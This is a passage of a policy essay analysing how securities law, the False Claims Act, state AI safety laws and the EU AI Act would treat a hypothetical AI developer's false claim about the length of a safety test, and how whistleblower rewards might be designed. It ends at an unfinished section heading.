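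In July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds. Cleary Gottlieb's *SDNY Court Dismisses Several SEC Claims Against SolarWinds and its CISO* quotes the company's public assurance that everything it did was "backed by sound security processes, procedures, and standards". The judge held that this and similar language in press releases, blog posts and podcasts was puffery, meaning praise too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. He let the SEC continue with its claims about passwords and access controls, because the Security Statement was specific and the SEC had alleged that the company's practices were very different.

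SolarWinds also argued that it had written the Security Statement for customers, not investors. The judge rejected this defence, saying that false statements on a public website can amount to securities fraud, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). By the same reasoning, "we test our models rigorously" would be puffery, but the four-week sentence would not, even though the company wrote its system card mainly for customers and researchers.

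The ruling also made it harder for the SEC to punish poor safety procedures when the company has said nothing false about them. The agency had argued that SolarWinds' weak security broke the rule requiring listed companies to keep adequate internal accounting controls. The judge held that this rule concerns the integrity of financial transactions, not flaws in software or networks. Ending an AI safety test early would be at least as far from the rule's purpose.

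The surviving claims never reached trial. Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues (2025), in *SolarWinds Dismissed*, recount that in April 2025 the SEC accepted that SolarWinds had carried out practices described in the Security Statement, including enforcing its password rules. The two sides announced a provisional settlement in July, but in November the SEC dropped the case permanently and the company paid nothing. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision only to "the exercise of its discretion". Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* notes that the company published the statement nearly a year before it had public shareholders, which made it harder to argue that the statement mattered to them.

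The SolarWinds case ended in dismissal after two years of litigation, so a whistleblower would have received no award. This outcome is only a partial guide to the four-week example, because SolarWinds had done at least some of what it claimed. The log in the example stops on the third day, which would be harder to explain. But Tannenbaum and colleagues see the dismissal as part of a shift by the SEC towards pursuing blatant misstatements that harm investors, and no investor in the example has yet lost anything.

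### Would investors care about the missing twenty-five days?

In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four-week sentence could meet this standard. Some developers present themselves to customers and governments as unusually careful, and one that lied about its testing could lose contracts or face investigations once the lie came out. The shorter test might also have let the company release a major product weeks earlier, which would affect revenue.

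The company would reply that one evaluation of one model made no difference to its value. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, and an investor studying a business that size might never read a sentence about test lengths. Some investors might even prefer shorter tests. The lie could still be material, since information can be important to people who welcome it, but that preference would complicate the argument that it was.

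Courts often look at how a company's share price changed when the truth emerged. If nobody outside the company knows that the test was short, there is no such price change to examine, so the SEC would have to argue about what investors would have done had they known. It would have a stronger case if the company had repeated the sentence in its prospectus or had shortened the tests of several models. On the example's facts alone, an SEC award seems possible but unlikely, especially as the agency now brings few cases against listed companies.

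### False claims for federal money

A False Claims Act suit requires a federal payment, and several frontier developers have federal customers. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use.

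Some federal customers have paid almost nothing for chatbots, which OpenAI and Anthropic each offered to agencies for $1 in August 2025. Triple damages on a $1 purchase would be $3, so a relator's reward would come almost entirely from a share of the penalties, which are roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim for payment.

The relator would also have to show that the test mattered to the agency's decision to pay. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), which began after a teenager died following treatment at a Massachusetts mental-health clinic. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for the work of many staff who lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that a supplier can be liable for billing for a specific service while concealing that it broke an important requirement, even if the bill contains no outright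 lie.

However, the Court described the materiality standard as "demanding". The breach must be important enough to have influenced the government's decision to pay. Showing that the government could have refused to pay if it had known is not enough. A contract that makes the requirement a condition of payment helps the relator but does not prove materiality on its own. If an agency knew about the breach and kept paying, that is strong evidence that the breach was not material.

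Suppose the fictional developer sells a federal agency access to its model for $10 million. If the contract doesn't mention safety testing and nobody at the agency read the system card, a qui tam suit would probably fail, because nothing connects the false sentence to the payment. If officials chose the model partly because of the four-week evaluation, the relator could argue that the company won the contract by deception, but would need evidence from inside the agency. The suit would be much stronger if the contract required the company to follow its safety framework or to certify that it had done so. Most such contracts are not fully public, so outsiders cannot tell how often they include these terms.

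Even a strong suit could fail if the agency learned about the short test but kept using and paying for the model because it depended on it. The company could then cite those payments as proof that the test did not matter. Aerojet tried a similar argument about its cybersecurity, although the judge let that case continue. If the model worked as the agency expected, the government may also have lost much less than $10 million, which would reduce the relator's share.

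An evaluator might also earn a reward under the state false claims laws that Berger and Lee studied if a state's pension fund owns shares in the developer, though this possibility is remote. Pension funds can now buy Anthropic's shares on the open market, and many already own shares in Alphabet and Meta. But the evaluator would still have to show that the length of a safety test mattered to an investor.

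### California's ban on false safety statements

California's SB 53 avoids most of these difficulties. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether they have done so, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Another clause, which also applies to smaller frontier developers, bans such statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it.

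The fictional developer would probably have broken SB 53 twice. It departed from its framework by putting the model into internal use after three days, and it made a false statement by publishing the system card. The first violation doesn't require the company to say anything, so an insider could report it before the system card appears. Neither violation requires an investor, a federal contract or an injured person.

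The statute does not define "materially", however, and it is unclear whose decision the statement has to affect. Under securities law the decision is an investor's, and under the False Claims Act it is the paying agency's. Under SB 53 a court might ask whether the truth would have mattered to state officials or members of the public who wanted to know how the company managed catastrophic risk. A company that described a three-day test as a four-week test would probably have made a materially false statement, but probably not if the test had lasted 27 days.

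SB 53 also exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If the policy employee had copied the sentence from the framework, and nobody who approved the system card knew about the short test, the company could plausibly claim good faith. It would still have to explain why it was reasonable to publish the sentence without asking the evaluators. In the example, people who approved the text knew it was false, so the exemption should not apply.

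Honest errors are more likely to fall within the exemption, but some will not. The fault that exposed the reasoning of several Anthropic models to the scoring system went unnoticed for a long time, and Redwood Research thought a modest check would have caught it. A company that said it had avoided such exposure without making that check might have acted in good faith but unreasonably, so an informant could have a case without proving that anyone lied.

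The penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. Even if a court counted the early internal use and the system card as separate violations, the fictional developer would owe at most $2 million for them. It might owe more if it had repeated the claim in the summaries of internal risk assessments that it must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

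The informant would receive none of this money. Even if the SEC won its own case over the same lie, the informant could not claim a share of it through the SEC's whistleblower programme, because the programme counts cases brought by state attorneys general only if they are criminal.

SB 53 will at least produce some evidence about how staff report when no reward is offered. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual, anonymised summary of reports from the safety staff the law specially protects. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret.

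### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its ban on false statements and its good-faith exemption, set out in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), are almost identical to California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and the law gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes "modest" and reports that the governor had pressed for lower penalties.

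Illinois enacted a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026. It contains the same offence, exemption and maximum penalties as New York's law. It also sends the penalties to a fund connected with the attorney general's office, which leaves no share for an informant. Developers do not have to publish a framework until January 2028, but the ban on false statements has no separate starting date, so it may apply from January 2027 to frameworks that companies have already published.

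From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials and must describe any important departures from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. A competent auditor who compared the four-week rule with the run logs could discover the short test without an informant. But the company can restrict copying and note-taking, and an auditor who checks only a sample of models might not include this one, so an evaluator's tip could still help the auditor find the right log.

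If Congress replaces these state laws with the FRONTIER Act, the bill's final text will determine whether a false four-week claim remains an offence.

### Much larger fines in Europe

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines on developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum fine it could face in 2027 is at least 3% of that, or about $1 billion. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million.

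The AI Act fits the example less neatly than California's law does, because it has no general ban on false statements in system cards. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them properly and reduce serious risks, and it allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. If the fictional developer sold its model in Europe, the Commission could ask whether three days of testing were enough. If the company then repeated the four-week claim in its answer, it could be fined separately for that.

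An insider's report could be very useful at that point, because the Commission's AI Office would know which records to request and what the company should find in them. But the office doesn't pay for such reports, however large the fine.

### The FTC and New York's call for informants

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation does not mean that any of them broke the law. The FTC could treat the four-week sentence as deceptive if it was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affected their choice of model. Businesses that buy AI tools for sensitive work might well care about testing, but most chatbot users have probably never opened a system card.

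For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek large penalties if the company later violates it. The FTC has no general reward programme, so an evaluator who helped it win such an order would not receive a reward.

New York went further in September 2026, when its attorney general, Letitia James, publicly encouraged people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to send confidential complaints through a secure website. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, she cited the RAISE Act, the federal law against hacking, a state data security law and her office's broad powers to bring civil cases.

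The laws on data security and hacking have little to do with a safety test that ended early. The RAISE Act is much more relevant, but it was not yet in force when James made her appeal. Until January, an evaluator reporting the four-week claim would have to hope that her office could use its general powers, such as those against fraud. The appeal offers confidentiality but no money.

### Promising less

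A developer that worries about liability can follow its framework more carefully, or it can write a framework that is easier to follow. The four-week rule could become weaker in several ways:

- **A fixed rule:** "Every model above the threshold passes a four-week evaluation before internal use." A three-day test breaks this rule, and a later claim to have followed it is false.
- **A rule with an exception:** "Evaluations normally last four weeks, but we may shorten them where appropriate." The company can say that three days were appropriate for this model, and an informant would have to show that nobody believed it.
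- **A general description:** "We evaluate our models before internal use." This is literally true after three days, and arguably after one.

The SolarWinds ruling gives companies a reason to make vaguer claims, since the specific Security Statement caused far more legal trouble than the general assurances. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* fears that the law's ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk altogether. Rewards could add to this pressure by making employees more likely to report false statements.

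The law limits this retreat. All three states forbid misleading statements as well as false ones, so a general statement could still break the law if it hid an important departure from what the company had said before. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could not quietly drop the four-week rule. SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they carried out for each new model and the results, though they can leave out how long a test lasted.

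New York's RAISE Act may demand more detail than California's SB 53. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, whereas the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. Regulators could use the RAISE Act's wording to reject a framework that says only that testing will be appropriate. California still has to decide how much detail to require, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) lists this among the early decisions that will shape how SB 53 works.

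Commercial pressure also discourages vagueness, because a company that wants customers to believe it tests more carefully than its competitors has to tell them something specific. But it can choose to be specific only about tests it is sure to complete. Without a legal minimum, it may be vaguest about the expensive tests it is most tempted to cut short, and an insider would then have no false statement to report.

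### The four-week claim under each law

The table assumes that the fictional developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue and sells its model in the United States and Europe.

| Route | Offence | Maximum penalty | Reward | Outcome for the four-week claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Misleading investors about a material fact | No fixed limit; can include what the company gained from the fraud | 10–30% of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million | Possible but unlikely; the SEC must show that the length of the test mattered to investors |
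| False Claims Act | A knowingly false claim for federal money | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim | 15–30% of the recovery | Fails unless a federal contract or purchase depended on the test |
| California SB 53 | Breaking the company's own framework, or a materially false statement about following it | $1 million per violation | None | Probably two violations |
| New York RAISE Act | Almost the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None | Probably a violation if the company makes the claim after 1 January 2027 |
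| Illinois SB 315 | Almost the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None | Probably a violation, though the duty to follow a framework starts only in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Inadequate evaluation, or misleading the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | Depends on whether three days were enough and what the company told the Commission |
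| FTC | Deceiving consumers | Usually an order first; penalties for disobeying it | None | Possible order, but probably no fine |

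## How large would an award have to be to matter to a frontier AI employee?

Legislators could add a reward to the laws that fit the four-week claim best, but it would change little unless the amount mattered to people who may own millions of dollars in shares. An evaluator deciding whether to report the three-day test faces roughly this comparison:

p × s × F + M ≥ L

- **p** is the chance that the tip ends in a payment. An agency has to read the tip, act on it, win the case and collect the money.
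- **s** is the informant's share.
- **F** is the sum the agency collects.
- **M** is the value the evaluator puts on doing right, measured as the most money she would give up to do it.
- **L** is what she expects to lose in salary, equity, career prospects and friendships.

She reports if the left side is at least as large as the right. People don't calculate this explicitly, but the formula shows which changes would affect the decision.

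The losses may start within weeks, while the average successful relator waited four years for the money. If the evaluator discounts future money by 10% a year, a dollar received in five years is worth 62 cents to her now, and a dollar received in ten years 39 cents. The examples below assume a five-year wait.

The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance of receiving an award. In fiscal 2024, the SEC paid 47 people and received about 11,000 tips, excluding those from two bulk senders. That suggests a chance of about 0.4%. Of the qui tam suits that Dey and colleagues studied, 18.5% settled. An evaluator with a run log should do much better than the average SEC tipster, but only if the false claim broke a law that the agency wants to enforce.

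### What an evaluator could lose

Pay at frontier developers is very high, and much of it is in shares. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The 110 staff at its British subsidiary cost an average of £2.3 million each that year, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. A few very large packages probably raise both averages. The median pay reported by Anthropic's engineers is much lower, at about $557,000 a year.

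Unvested equity, which employees normally forfeit if they leave, can be worth far more than a year's pay. On 30 September 2026, holders of Anthropic stock options had paper gains of $119 billion, about $73 billion of it on vested options, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). The remaining $46 billion averages about $8.7 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, though early staff probably hold a large part of it.

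Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which become shares if the employee stays long enough and other conditions are met. At the end of June, it had yet to record $23.7 billion of their cost, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That is about $4.5 million per employee. The units may be worth more than this accounting figure now that the share price has risen.

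Suppose an evaluator has $4.5 million in unvested equity. If the company dismisses her, she loses $6 million: the equity, a year's salary of about $300,000, and $240,000 a year for five years because her next job pays less. The relators in Dey and colleagues' study later earned only about $6,000 a year less than similar colleagues, but few employers outside the frontier developers could match her pay. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample, so she might put the chance of this outcome at 50%. Her expected loss, L, is then $3 million. For an early employee with $22.5 million in unvested equity and otherwise the same losses, L is $12 million.

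These figures leave out friendships, which are hard to price. Social pressure discouraged at least 47% of the whistleblowers in the sample, and Beri and Baker expect it to be strong in AI because the industry is small and close-knit. But evaluators who keep quiet may have to explain why if another evaluator reports first, which makes reporting somewhat more attractive than the formula implies.

### Three possible fines

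The first two cases assume reward rules that do not exist. In all three, M is zero at first, so the evaluator cares only about money.

California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million. If the state paid informants 30%, the award would be $300,000, worth about $186,000 after a five-year delay. Even if payment were certain, the evaluator would be $2.8 million short. The award could outweigh her losses only if she were almost sure to stay anonymous. The chance of losing her $6 million would have to be below about 3% if payment were certain, and below 0.6% if the chance of payment were 18.5%.

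The EU's AI Act allows **fines of up to 3% of turnover**. On a turnover of $20 billion, which is less than Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, the maximum fine would be $600 million. An award of 10–30% of that fine would be $60 million to $180 million, or $37 million to $112 million after discounting for the delay. The evaluator would come out ahead if p were above 8% for a 10% award, or above about 3% for a 30% award. But a first violation that harmed nobody might bring a fine much smaller than the maximum, so the table also includes one of $60 million.

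An agency might order the company to correct its system card without fining it. The award would then be zero, whatever the share and however strong the evidence, and the evaluator would report only if M is at least as large as L.

| Fine | Share | Award | Value after five years' delay | p needed if L is $3 million | p needed if L is $12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Nothing | Nothing | Never enough | Never enough |
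| $1 million | 30% | $300,000 | $186,000 | Never enough | Never enough |
| $60 million | 10% | $6 million | $3.7 million | 81% | Never enough |
| $60 million | 30% | $18 million | $11.2 million | 27% | Never enough |
| $600 million | 10% | $60 million | $37 million | 8% | 32% |
| $600 million | 30% | $180 million | $112 million | 3% | 11% |

If p is 0.4%, as for SEC tips, reporting does not pay on average in any row of the table. If p is 18.5%, as for qui tam suits, reporting pays on average for the typical evaluator when the fine is $600 million but not when it is $60 million, even with a 30% share. For the early employee, it pays only in the last row. The real thresholds are probably higher, because most people would rather keep $3 million than take an 8% chance of $37 million.

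### Does equity buy silence?

An employee's shares can discourage reporting even if the company never threatens to take them away. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined stock options granted to ordinary staff at companies that shareholders had accused of misreporting their finances. The sample covered 784 cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011 (Columbia Business School, 2016).

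Companies accused of misreporting granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares while the alleged misreporting continued, compared with 1.62% at other companies, according to Posner (2016). The accused companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options over 1.37% of their shares, compared with 2.44% at those where nobody did. The researchers suggest that managers used options to discourage whistleblowing. False accounts usually inflate the share price, so an employee with options gains from staying silent.

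The data fit this explanation but do not establish it. The accused companies were already granting options over 2.17% of their shares before the misreporting began, so much of the gap between them and other companies predates it. Fast-growing companies might both pay more in options and be more prone to misreporting. The researchers call their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why employees kept quiet. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published response, a Berkeley academic also finds it "puzzling in several respects" and calls for more research to rule out other explanations. The SEC's rewards began only in August 2011, so the study cannot show whether a large award would have outweighed the options.

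Equity could also encourage reporting. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* describes an argument that employees with shares should want to stop fraud before it grows, because this protects the company's long-term value. That seems most plausible for someone who has to hold the shares for years and expects the truth to come out anyway. But a false safety claim may never be exposed, and correcting it could delay a product.

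Frontier developers use equity to recruit and keep staff. It may also help hide false safety claims, though nothing in these figures suggests that developers grant it for that purpose. In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, the head of Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, says very few employees have left Anthropic and staff understand what they could give up by leaving. An employee who won't resign for fear of losing unvested shares has the same reason not to risk being fired for reporting a false claim.

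Vested shares instead give staff a stake in the share price. A $600 million fine would be only 0.03% of the value of a $2 trillion company, but the company might also lose customers if a lie about testing were exposed. If the shares fell by 5%, an employee with $10 million of them would lose $500,000. Colleagues with similar holdings would lose as much, which could make the whistleblower very unpopular. She could not safely sell first, since trading on what she knew might be illegal. Anthropic also limits early sales by staff to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and another 35% after its annual results.

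Wealth can also make people braver. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites an estimate by the firm Hill that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million in equity, though Khaleej Times notes that Reuters could not verify an earlier Hill estimate. Someone who could live comfortably on vested shares may be more willing to risk the rest, but an award would also matter less to them. Some employees may also have moral reasons not to report. Anthropic matches some employees' donations of vested shares three to one, so a person who plans to give away most of their wealth might think they could do more good by staying.

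### Why a small fine may call for a larger reward

In *Of snitches and riches*, Givati looks for the smallest reward that would deter a company from committing a violation. The reward must be larger when the company would gain more relative to the penalty, when the informant would lose more by reporting, and when a true report is more likely to fail. He says young employees at a start-up may therefore need a larger reward than car workers close to retirement, because they have more future work to lose.

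Suppose the fictional developer gains $50 million by using its model twenty-five days early. If the fine is $600 million, an 8% chance of paying it is enough to cancel the gain. If the fine is $60 million, the chance has to be 83%, which requires a larger reward because many more employees must be willing to report. Givati concludes that less serious violations may need larger rewards than serious ones, because the law often punishes them more lightly. If the fine is only $1 million, the developer profits even if it is certain to pay, so no reward could make the violation unprofitable through the fine alone.

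However, a larger personal loss does not always justify a larger reward. In *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, Givati finds that the best reward rises with the informant's loss over some range and falls over another. This may be because a reward large enough to persuade people with a great deal to lose would also attract too many false reports. Beri and Baker describe the reward in this model as simply rising with the informant's loss. They suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher share than the SEC's 10–30%, unless the penalties are large enough to provide the extra incentive.

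The risk of collusion limits how large an award can be. Beri and Baker point out that if the reward were larger than the fine, a company and an informant could arrange a violation, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the difference. A company worth $2 trillion would be unlikely to admit to lying for a few million dollars, but a small developer might. If California kept awards within this limit, even an award of the entire $1 million fine would be worth only about $620,000 to an informant after discounting for the delay. California would have to raise the fine to offer an award large enough to matter to the typical evaluator.

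A company might also try to buy silence, although such a deal would usually be illegal. If a report were certain to lead to the $600 million fine and the reward were 10% of it, any of the nine people who knew about the short test could earn $60 million by reporting alone. Matching that for all nine would cost the company $540 million, which is less than the fine. At a 30% share, it would cost $1.62 billion. A higher share therefore makes silence harder to buy when many people know, but the company could still outbid the reward if only one person knew.

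Very large awards could change how companies hire. In the model in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024), an employer may turn down a productive applicant for fear that they will later report a violation. A developer might employ fewer evaluators or tell each of them less, which would leave fewer people able to check a process claim. Iwasaki also found that large outside rewards can drive out internal reporting, which is another reason to limit the size of awards.

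### A reward as insurance

Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had moral motives, so some of their silent colleagues may also want to report and be held back only by fear of what they would lose. For them, a reward mainly compensates for that loss. If the evaluator would give up $2.5 million to have the false claim corrected, the award has to cover only the remaining $500,000 of her expected loss. With a $60 million fine and a 30% share, the chance of payment she needs to justify reporting falls from 27% to about 4%.

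Iwasaki supports this view of rewards in Whistleblower Network News' *international criticism of whistleblower rewards shown to be unsubstantiated*. He argues that laws against retaliation do not fully prevent the harm, so authorities should add rewards "that reflect the risks whistleblowers take". People who dislike the idea of profiting from a report might accept money that only replaces what they lost.

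But a share of a fine is poor insurance, because it depends on whether the case succeeds, not on what happens to the informant. If p is 18.5%, more than four in five informants get nothing, even if they lose their jobs. Another informant who stays anonymous and keeps her job might receive $180 million. The award would have to be about $26 million to make up for an expected loss of $3 million at those odds, which is more than four times what the evaluator would lose if dismissed.

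Real insurance would pay her the $6 million when she lost her job, regardless of what happened to her tip. Someone would then have to value her unvested shares and decide whether the dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders still cannot tell whether OpenAI was retaliating against the researchers it dismissed in October. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work would also have a reason to file a weak report first.

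An evaluator who thinks three days of testing were probably enough has an M close to zero, so insurance would not persuade her to report. But an agency does not need her report if a colleague with the same evidence is willing to come forward. Nine people know about the short test, and covering the losses of whichever evaluator cares most about it could be enough.

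## How should a reward programme for frontier AI be designed?

No legislature appears to have drafted a law to pay people for exposing false AI safety claims, but a few research papers, two guides for lawmakers and a bill on chip smuggling contain most of what such a law would need.

### Proposals on paper

Beri and Baker make the most detailed proposal, for a single AI whistleblower office covering the whole industry. Two of their ten recommendations concern money. Informants should receive a large percentage of the sanction, and the sanction should be high enough to cancel what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. They also recommend a ban on retaliation, which the government would ideally enforce without waiting for a complaint, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence. (At least four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied received death threats.)

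The other recommendations are about the office itself. It should let people report anonymously, protect informants' identities from hackers and have enough staff to process the tips it receives. It should publicise the programme through press releases and mandatory training, and seek endorsements from officials and industry leaders. It could also advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical.

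Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide published by AIWI, cover legal protection more thoroughly but do not propose rewards. Their closest suggestion is that fines for retaliation should ideally go to the whistleblower instead of the state. An informant who stayed anonymous and kept her job would get nothing from this rule.

*Certified Safe* calls for rewarding whistleblowers as well as protecting them, but does not say how large the rewards should be or who should pay them. It recommends rewards largely as a defence against companies secretly using a model internally before a regulator has approved it, which is close to what happens in the four-week example.

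### The bill on chip smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who tell the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about illegal exports, including those of advanced AI chips. Senators introduced it in April 2025 and House members followed in November, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, as Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*.

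The bill must also pass the House before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Attaching it to the annual defence bill could speed it up. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists three chip bills already in the Senate's version, and this bill is not among them.

The Senate text, reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026), follows the SEC programme closely. Informants would share 10–30% of the fine the government collects, but with no $1 million minimum. They would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would then have to open a formal investigation. It would update the informant at least every 90 days and could ban people who repeatedly sent reports it found not credible.

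An AI safety programme could copy most of these rules, but it could not count on similar fines, because a false statement about a safety test has no shipment value on which to base them. Export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, and Lawfare reports that several smuggling cases from 2024 involved shipments worth more than $100 million each. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, predicts that the export programme will probably pay for itself.

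None of the main federal bills on AI safety appears to offer a reward. Grassley's bill does not, and Sayidali and colleagues describe protections but no reward in the Great American AI Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic shared with members of Congress would protect whistleblowers and require developers to publish safety plans, but the article mentions no payment for informants.

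### What should count as a violation?

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before California passed SB 53, argues that the law should protect people who report a substantial and specific danger even if no one has broken a law. Ganz and Koch take a similar view. This rule suits protection but would work badly for rewards. If no one has broken a law, there is no fine on which to base a reward, so officials would have to put a price on harm that might never happen.

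Rewarding reports of broken safety rules would be simpler. Under the licensing system in *Certified Safe*, a company would need approval before training a very large model and again before deploying it. A whistleblower could prove a violation by showing that the company had used the model without approval, whatever it had told the public. But a regulator would first have to write down what makes a model safe enough to approve, which *Certified Safe* describes as perhaps the most serious obstacle to its plan.

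California's approach avoids this difficulty because the company writes the rules and is legally required to follow them. A reward based on SB 53 could cover both the early internal use of the model and the false system card. However, companies may respond by writing vaguer frameworks. Legislators could limit the effect of this by requiring every system card to give the start and end dates of each dangerous-capability test and the version of the model tested. Even a company with a vague framework would then have to publish some statements specific enough for an insider to disprove.

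Beri and Baker suggest introducing a programme slowly, for instance by applying it to a few laws first and adding others later. They worry that companies could use a very generous programme as a reason to resist audits. A programme could follow this advice by starting with false statements about completed tests, since run logs can settle most such cases.

### Should people whose job is checking be able to claim?

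The chip bill largely copies the SEC's limits on awards to compliance and audit staff. These limits discourage such staff from bypassing the controls they run. Beri and Baker add that auditors may already have enough incentive to report wrongdoing, so they may not need the same reward as other people.

If an AI programme copied these limits, a developer could argue that safety testing is a compliance function and that its evaluators therefore cannot claim rewards. This would exclude the people with the best evidence. But evaluators are paid to find out what a model can do, not to check whether the company describes their work truthfully. A narrower rule could restrict only people who review the company's public safety statements or investigate complaints about them.

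| Staff who know about the short test | Under the chip bill's wording | Under a narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators (three) | Unclear; depends on whether testing counts as compliance | Can claim |
| Training engineers (two) and security staff (one) | Can probably claim | Can claim |
| Policy staff (one) | Unclear; depends on whether the job includes compliance | Can claim 120 days after reporting internally |
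| Executives (two) | Can probably claim, unless they handle reports of violations | Can claim, except whoever ordered the short test |

The last row shows a gap in the chip bill, which does not reduce awards for people who took part in the violation. An AI programme would need to reduce them. Otherwise an executive could order a short test, approve the false claim and then collect a reward for reporting both.

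Evaluators also need explicit legal protection for "duty speech", Ganz and Koch's term for concerns that employees raise as a normal part of their work. Without it, a company could argue that whistleblower law did not cover an evaluator who told her manager about the missing twenty-five days, because she was only doing her job.

Sayidali and colleagues point out that the current federal bills cover only people a company pays, whereas the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years. They want the law to cover unpaid academics and invited testers, who can lose access to a model if they find something inconvenient. LawAI also favours covering unpaid advisers. A programme could reward these people but exclude the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, at least for problems their contract already obliges them to report. The auditors would still need protection, since a developer could replace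 them with a less careful firm the following year.

### Where would the money come from?

Beri and Baker favour paying whistleblowers a share of the sanction, as the SEC programme does. This costs taxpayers little and pays more for exposing more serious violations. But if fines are small, the programme may not cover its own costs. Ten staff at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, more than two maximum fines under SB 53.

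Raising the fines would be the simplest solution. Legislators could also let the agency pay a fixed sum for each false claim it confirms, whatever the fine. None of the AI proposals recommends this, but Britain's competition authority already caps its payments for information about cartels at a fixed amount. Fixed sums are easy for informants to understand, and an agency could pay them sooner, without first collecting a fine. But a sum large enough for a frontier AI employee might look excessive for a minor false statement at a small company.

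Either method could use a standing fund. The chip bill would create one from the fines in cases that began with a tip. The fund would pay awards and the programme's running costs, and could pay for other enforcement once the department had paid all outstanding awards. Any surplus at the end of the year would go to the Treasury. BIS would cover expenses from its existing budget until the first fines arrived.

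A fund for AI safety claims would need another source of income if fines stayed low. A levy of 0.1% on revenue would have raised about $33 million from Anthropic alone in the first nine months of 2026. However, honest developers would then pay to expose dishonest ones. They might object less if the company that made the false claim had to repay the award to the fund as well as pay its fine. Repayment would also guard against collusion between a small developer and an informant. But California's legislators have already cut the fines in SB 53, and they might see a $10 million repayment as effectively a larger fine.

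### Should informants be able to sue alone?

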